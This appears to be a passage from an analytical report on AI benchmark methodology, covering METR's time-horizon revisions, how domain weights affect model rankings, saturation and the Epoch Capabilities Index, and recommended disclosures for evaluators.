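| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | −21% |

On the new task suite, estimated time horizons were lower for older models and higher for newer ones, so growth looked faster. GPT-5's time horizon was 16 times that of the November 2023 GPT-4 on the old suite and 59 times on the new one. Extending each suite's trend for two years predicts that time horizons will grow about 21-fold on the old suite and 48-fold on the new one.

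METR also changed the software that runs the tests, but attributes only a small part of the differences to it, and most to the tasks and random variation between runs. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for selecting them. Drawing tasks at random from a fixed catalogue is meant to prevent this problem.

The new doubling time lies within the old estimate's margin of error, 129 to 211 days. This is only limited evidence that the result doesn't depend on the tasks chosen, because the margin describes how much the estimate might vary with a completely new set of tasks, while these two suites share 155 tasks. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but METR had to reuse the old estimates for the earliest models, so that figure could not change much.

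The larger suite improved precision. The upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times its estimate to 2.3 times. Human completion times remain a weakness, since METR measured them for only five of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest.

A few tasks can greatly change the estimated time horizon of a model near the top of the suite's range. In March 2026, METR recalculated its results without the 34 tasks that anyone can read online. Most models' time horizons changed by 5% to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's, then the highest, fell from 11 h 59 min to 7 h 11 min. Almost all of the fall came from five research-engineering tasks, on which Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, so the high scores appear genuine. Neither estimate is clearly right, because the two are based on different mixes of work.

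The time horizon also depends on the shape of the fitted curve. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change could only improve its results. Occasional failures on easy tasks flatten the curve, and a flatter curve reaches 50% success at a longer task length. The suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours to constrain the curve. METR still considers the mix of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction, while its rule for weighting families of tasks matters much less.

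Nguyen and Fithian question whether equal jumps on METR's chart represent equal progress. They let the data determine how difficulty for AI rises with human time, instead of assuming a straight line on a logarithmic scale. They found that difficulty is nearly flat for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curves also predicted results on unseen task families better than a straight line did, whether they weighted tasks equally, weighted families equally, or used METR's compromise between the two.

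This may help explain the January revision. Both estimates for the November 2023 GPT-4 lie in the flat region, where a small difference in performance produces a large difference in time horizon. The 57% fall between them is probably weak evidence about the model's ability, but it still makes the trend steeper.

Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that the estimates have grown exponentially. They list questions that anyone should ask of such a measure, starting with whether its tasks represent real work. They assume that the tasks in METR's suite do.

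METR warns that time horizon estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current suite. It added the warning in May 2026, along with its estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Stronger models have appeared since then, so METR can probably use the suite to confirm that a leading model's time horizon is long, but not to measure how long it is.

### When weights hardly matter

If models that do well in one domain also do well in the others, most sets of weights produce nearly the same ranking. Samuel Wilks showed in 1938 that two weighted totals of the same positively correlated tests become almost perfectly correlated as the number of tests grows. In 1979 Robyn Dawes argued that equal weights often predict outcomes, such as students' later grades, about as well as fitted weights do.

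The effect is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose k tests have equally variable scores and every pair has a correlation of r. The correlation between the equally weighted total and a total with weights w<sub>i</sub> is

√[(r + (1 − r)/k) / (r + (1 − r) Σ w<sub>i</sub>²)].

In *Benchmark correlations*, the research group Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between pairs of widely used benchmarks, which is a realistic value for r. The median was nearly as high for pairs from different subjects. If an evaluator started with six such benchmarks weighted equally, then gave one of them half the weight and the others 10% each, the new total score would have a correlation of 0.98 with the old one. If the six benchmarks were uncorrelated, that figure would be 0.75.

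At a correlation of 0.98, a typical model still moves by about a fifth of the standard deviation of the totals. That is too little to bring a weak model near the top, but more than enough to reorder several leaders with almost equal scores. Sha and Zhao's result is therefore compatible with Wilks's.

Epoch AI also warns that correlations are high partly because the models come from many different years. A model from 2025 will beat one from 2019 on almost any benchmark. Weights matter more to a buyer choosing between this year's leading models, a much narrower group in which one model may be better at mathematics and another at following instructions.

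In the next table, two evaluators weight the same two equally variable benchmarks. One gives them 75% and 25% of the weight, and the other does the reverse. The last column gives the highest correlation that any single total can have with both benchmarks at once, which is √((1 + r)/2) by a theorem that Sha and Zhao prove.

| Correlation between the benchmarks | Correlation between the two evaluators' totals | Best a total can do for both benchmarks |
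|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| −0.64 | −0.06 | 0.42 |

The first and last rows use correlations from the leaderboard. BBH and MMLU-Pro rank the leaderboard's models almost identically, so their weights hardly matter. In the selection of 188 models where MATH and MuSR scores are negatively correlated, the two evaluators' rankings would be almost unrelated.

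High correlations between domains may not last. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* suggests they may arise because companies make sure every release improves in many domains, even though the work in each domain is largely separate. If so, a company that specialized could produce a model with much more uneven abilities, and the choice of weights would matter again. Even if the correlations were perfect, changing the weights could still change the models' scores, though not their ranking.

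### More variety, less stability

A balanced suite combines different kinds of work, so its tasks are more likely to rank models differently. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, treat combining these rankings as a voting problem, with tasks as voters and models as candidates. They measure diversity by how much the tasks' rankings differ, and sensitivity by how far the final ranking can move after a change that should be irrelevant.

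For benchmarks that average scores, the irrelevant change Zhang and Hardt consider is replacing some of a task's correct answers with random ones. Suppose two models score 80% and 60% on a yes-or-no task. If half the answers become random, the expected scores are 65% and 55%. The order is the same but the gap is half as large, so the task has half as much influence on how the models rank on the average. Randomizing answers therefore has the same effect on the ranking as lowering the task's weight, and Zhang and Hardt search for the weights that change the ranking most.

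Across seven benchmarks and three artificial comparison cases, diversity and sensitivity had a correlation of 0.96. GLUE, a collection of similar language tasks, had low diversity, and even the worst weights could reverse the order of only 11% of model pairs. An earlier version of the Open LLM Leaderboard had much more varied tasks, and 54% of its pairs could change order.

These results are worst cases. The search could reduce some tasks to about a hundredth of their original influence, which no sensible builder would do. But even when no task could lose more than half of its influence, the worst choice of weights reversed the order of 13% of the pairs of models on the leaderboard and moved one of the 100 models by about 45 places.

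A stable ranking is a poor measure of a suite's quality by itself. A suite that repeated one task a hundred times would give the same ranking under any weights, because every copy would rank the systems the same way. Adding legal work to a programming suite will probably make the ranking more sensitive to the weights, and the builder can respond by justifying the weights and publishing alternatives.

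Benchmarks that combine rankings have a different problem, because adding a model can change the order of the others. Zhang and Hardt give an example with nine tasks. Four tasks rank three models in the order A, B, C; three rank them B, C, A; and two rank them C, A, B. If the score is the number of times a model beats another, A and B tie with ten wins each. A fourth model, D, is then added, and it ranks between B and C on the first seven tasks and last on the other two. B beats D nine times and A beats it only six, so B now leads A by 19 to 16, although the order of A and B is unchanged on every task.

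Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that any method of combining rankings that avoids every problem of this kind for all possible sets of votes must break some other reasonable rule, such as not letting one voter decide everything. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, reply that benchmarks don't produce all possible sets of votes. In their main analysis, metrics such as accuracy and speed act as the voters, and one model beats another if it does better on more metrics. This can produce a circle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and they found such circles in 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects.

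They identify three conditions under which majority votes give a consistent order. The easiest to picture is single-peakedness, which holds if the models can be placed along a line, say from small to large, so that each metric ranks models highest at one point and lower the further they are from it in either direction. Speed might peak at the small end, accuracy at the large end, and a measure of value for money somewhere between. In 1,426 (41%) of the 3,486 combinations of models and metrics they tested, the condition held for all 57 subjects.

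Builders could run the same check with tasks or domains as the voters. This would help those who combine rankings, but it would do little for those who average scores, because averaging can't produce a circular ranking and adding a model doesn't change the other models' averages. The ranking still depends on the weights, and the three conditions don't determine what those should be.

### When a domain becomes too easy

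A domain's influence can also change while the suite stays the same. Once leading models solve nearly every task in a domain, their scores bunch together near 100% and have little effect on the ranking. Suppose software and law have equal weights, and models' scores in the two are uncorrelated and equally variable. If models then improve at software and the standard deviation of their software scores falls from 10 points to 2, software's share of the variance in the total falls from half to 4%.

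The ranking now depends almost entirely on the law tasks. Builders can restore the influence of the software tasks by using harder ones, but a score of 60% on the new suite will not mean the same as 60% on the old one.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) offers a way to connect the two. It treats each model as having one level of ability, C, and each benchmark as having a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the expected score as

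1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A model scores 50% on a benchmark when its ability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has an ability of 130 and GPT-5 has 150, and estimates all the other values together from the benchmark results. It can compare an old model and a new one that were tested on different benchmarks if other models were tested on both. Those models' scores show how much harder one benchmark is than the other.

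The formula also describes saturation. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a difficulty of about 145 and a slope of 0.21. A rise in ability from 140 to 150 lifts the expected score from 25% to 72%, but a rise from 160 to 170 lifts it only from about 96% to 99%. WeirdML, with the same difficulty and a slope of 0.08, separates models near 145 less sharply but remains useful over a wider range. *A benchmark is a sensor* adds that even a steep curve gives an imprecise estimate of ability if scores scatter widely around it.

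Epoch AI's index has no importance weights. According to Epoch AI, benchmarks that provide more information about ability count for more, and specialized models may score low even if they are very capable in their field. The choice of benchmarks also affects what the index measures. The general index includes almost no cybersecurity tests, so Epoch AI added 34 to create a separate cyber index. It also publishes indices for mathematics and software engineering. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* cautions that these domain indices all grow at the same overall pace by construction. They can therefore show that a model is unusually good at mathematics, but not whether AI has improved faster at mathematics than at software engineering.

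Linking old and new benchmarks works best when they test similar abilities. If builders replaced software tasks with legal ones, a model trained mainly on programming would appear to have lost ability, although only the subject had changed. Builders should therefore link tasks within each domain and then apply fixed importance weights to the domain scores. Estimates can also change as new results arrive, even for models nobody has retested, so each published estimate needs a date.

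### One number, a profile or a range?

A single total is the easiest result to use, and someone who has to pick one model for all purposes needs something like it, but totals favour consistency. *Lost in Aggregation* (2026) added an imaginary model that always came, for example, third to a leaderboard for predictions from tables of data. This model could do well on several of the leaderboard's measures without being the best on any dataset. Totals can also hide a model that is the only good choice for one job.

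With a profile of separate domain scores, a law firm can look at the legal score and ignore the rest. But each score is less precise than an overall score because it is based on fewer tasks, and in a profile of 20 domains, any of the 20 scores could look like a strength by chance. Readers who need to make one decision also have to combine the scores themselves, and many will probably just average them.

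A range of totals shows how much the total depends on the weights. In the four-domain example, the first model's success rates in software, management, science and law are 90, 50, 60 and 40%, and its rival's are 80, 60, 65 and 55%. If reasonable people might move each importance weight by up to 10 percentage points, the totals can vary as follows.

| Weights (software / management / science / law) | First model | Rival | Rival's lead |
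|---|---|---|---|
| Importance weights: 10 / 50 / 15 / 25 | 53% | 61.5% | 8.5 points |
| Best for the first model: 20 / 40 / 25 / 15 | 59% | 64.5% | 5.5 points |
| Worst for the first model: 0 / 60 / 5 / 35 | 47% | 58.5% | 11.5 points |

The rival leads by at least 5.5 points under every set of weights allowed here, even though the two ranges, 47 to 59% and 58.5 to 64.5%, overlap slightly. Evaluators who compare models should therefore publish the range of the difference, calculated with the same weights for both. Even if every possible division of the weight were equally likely, the rival would lead in 87% of cases. It would lose only if software had much more weight.

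The result depends on which weights count as reasonable, so builders should set limits on the weights before testing. The range of results across those weights also leaves out sampling error. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) recommends giving a margin of error for a model's rank, such as second to fifth place, and not just for its score. This method has been tried on only one benchmark, and builders of a suite would need to combine it with the range across weights.

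Some benchmarks already publish such checks. *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (2026) ranks models by how well they adjust the certainty of their language, and recalculates the ranking under several scoring rules. The same four models stayed at the top under every combined rule, but the order of the first three depended on the weights. Reporting results this way is useful because it helps readers see which claims to trust.

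For most suites, the best choice is to report a main total with weights fixed in advance, a profile beside it, and the range of any difference the evaluators want to emphasize. Dangerous capabilities instead need separate results and no total.

### What evaluators should disclose

Readers can judge these choices only if they know what they were. A report on a suite should include:

- the name and version of the catalogue, and the parts of it that builders left out
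- the main set of importance weights, the reasons for them, and a dated record that builders fixed them before seeing results
- the rule for drawing tasks, and the number of tasks and task families in each domain
- each domain's score with its margin of error, and its effective weight among the models tested
- the results under the alternative weights that builders named beforehand, including any that reverse a main finding
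- the test settings, such as instructions, tools, time limits and the treatment of refusals
- every change since the previous version of the suite.

When the weights were chosen matters, because anyone choosing them after seeing the results could have put any of at least 23 models first on the Open LLM Leaderboard. Changing the weights also changes what a pass mark of 60% means. *StoreBench* set its pass marks for the main total, so it doesn't recalculate its pass rates under other weights.

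When the catalogue or the tasks change, evaluators should run several old and new models on both versions and publish both sets of results. METR did this in January 2026, so readers can see that the fall in doubling time from 165 to 131 days came partly from the new tasks. If it had published only the new figures, the fall would have looked like faster AI progress.
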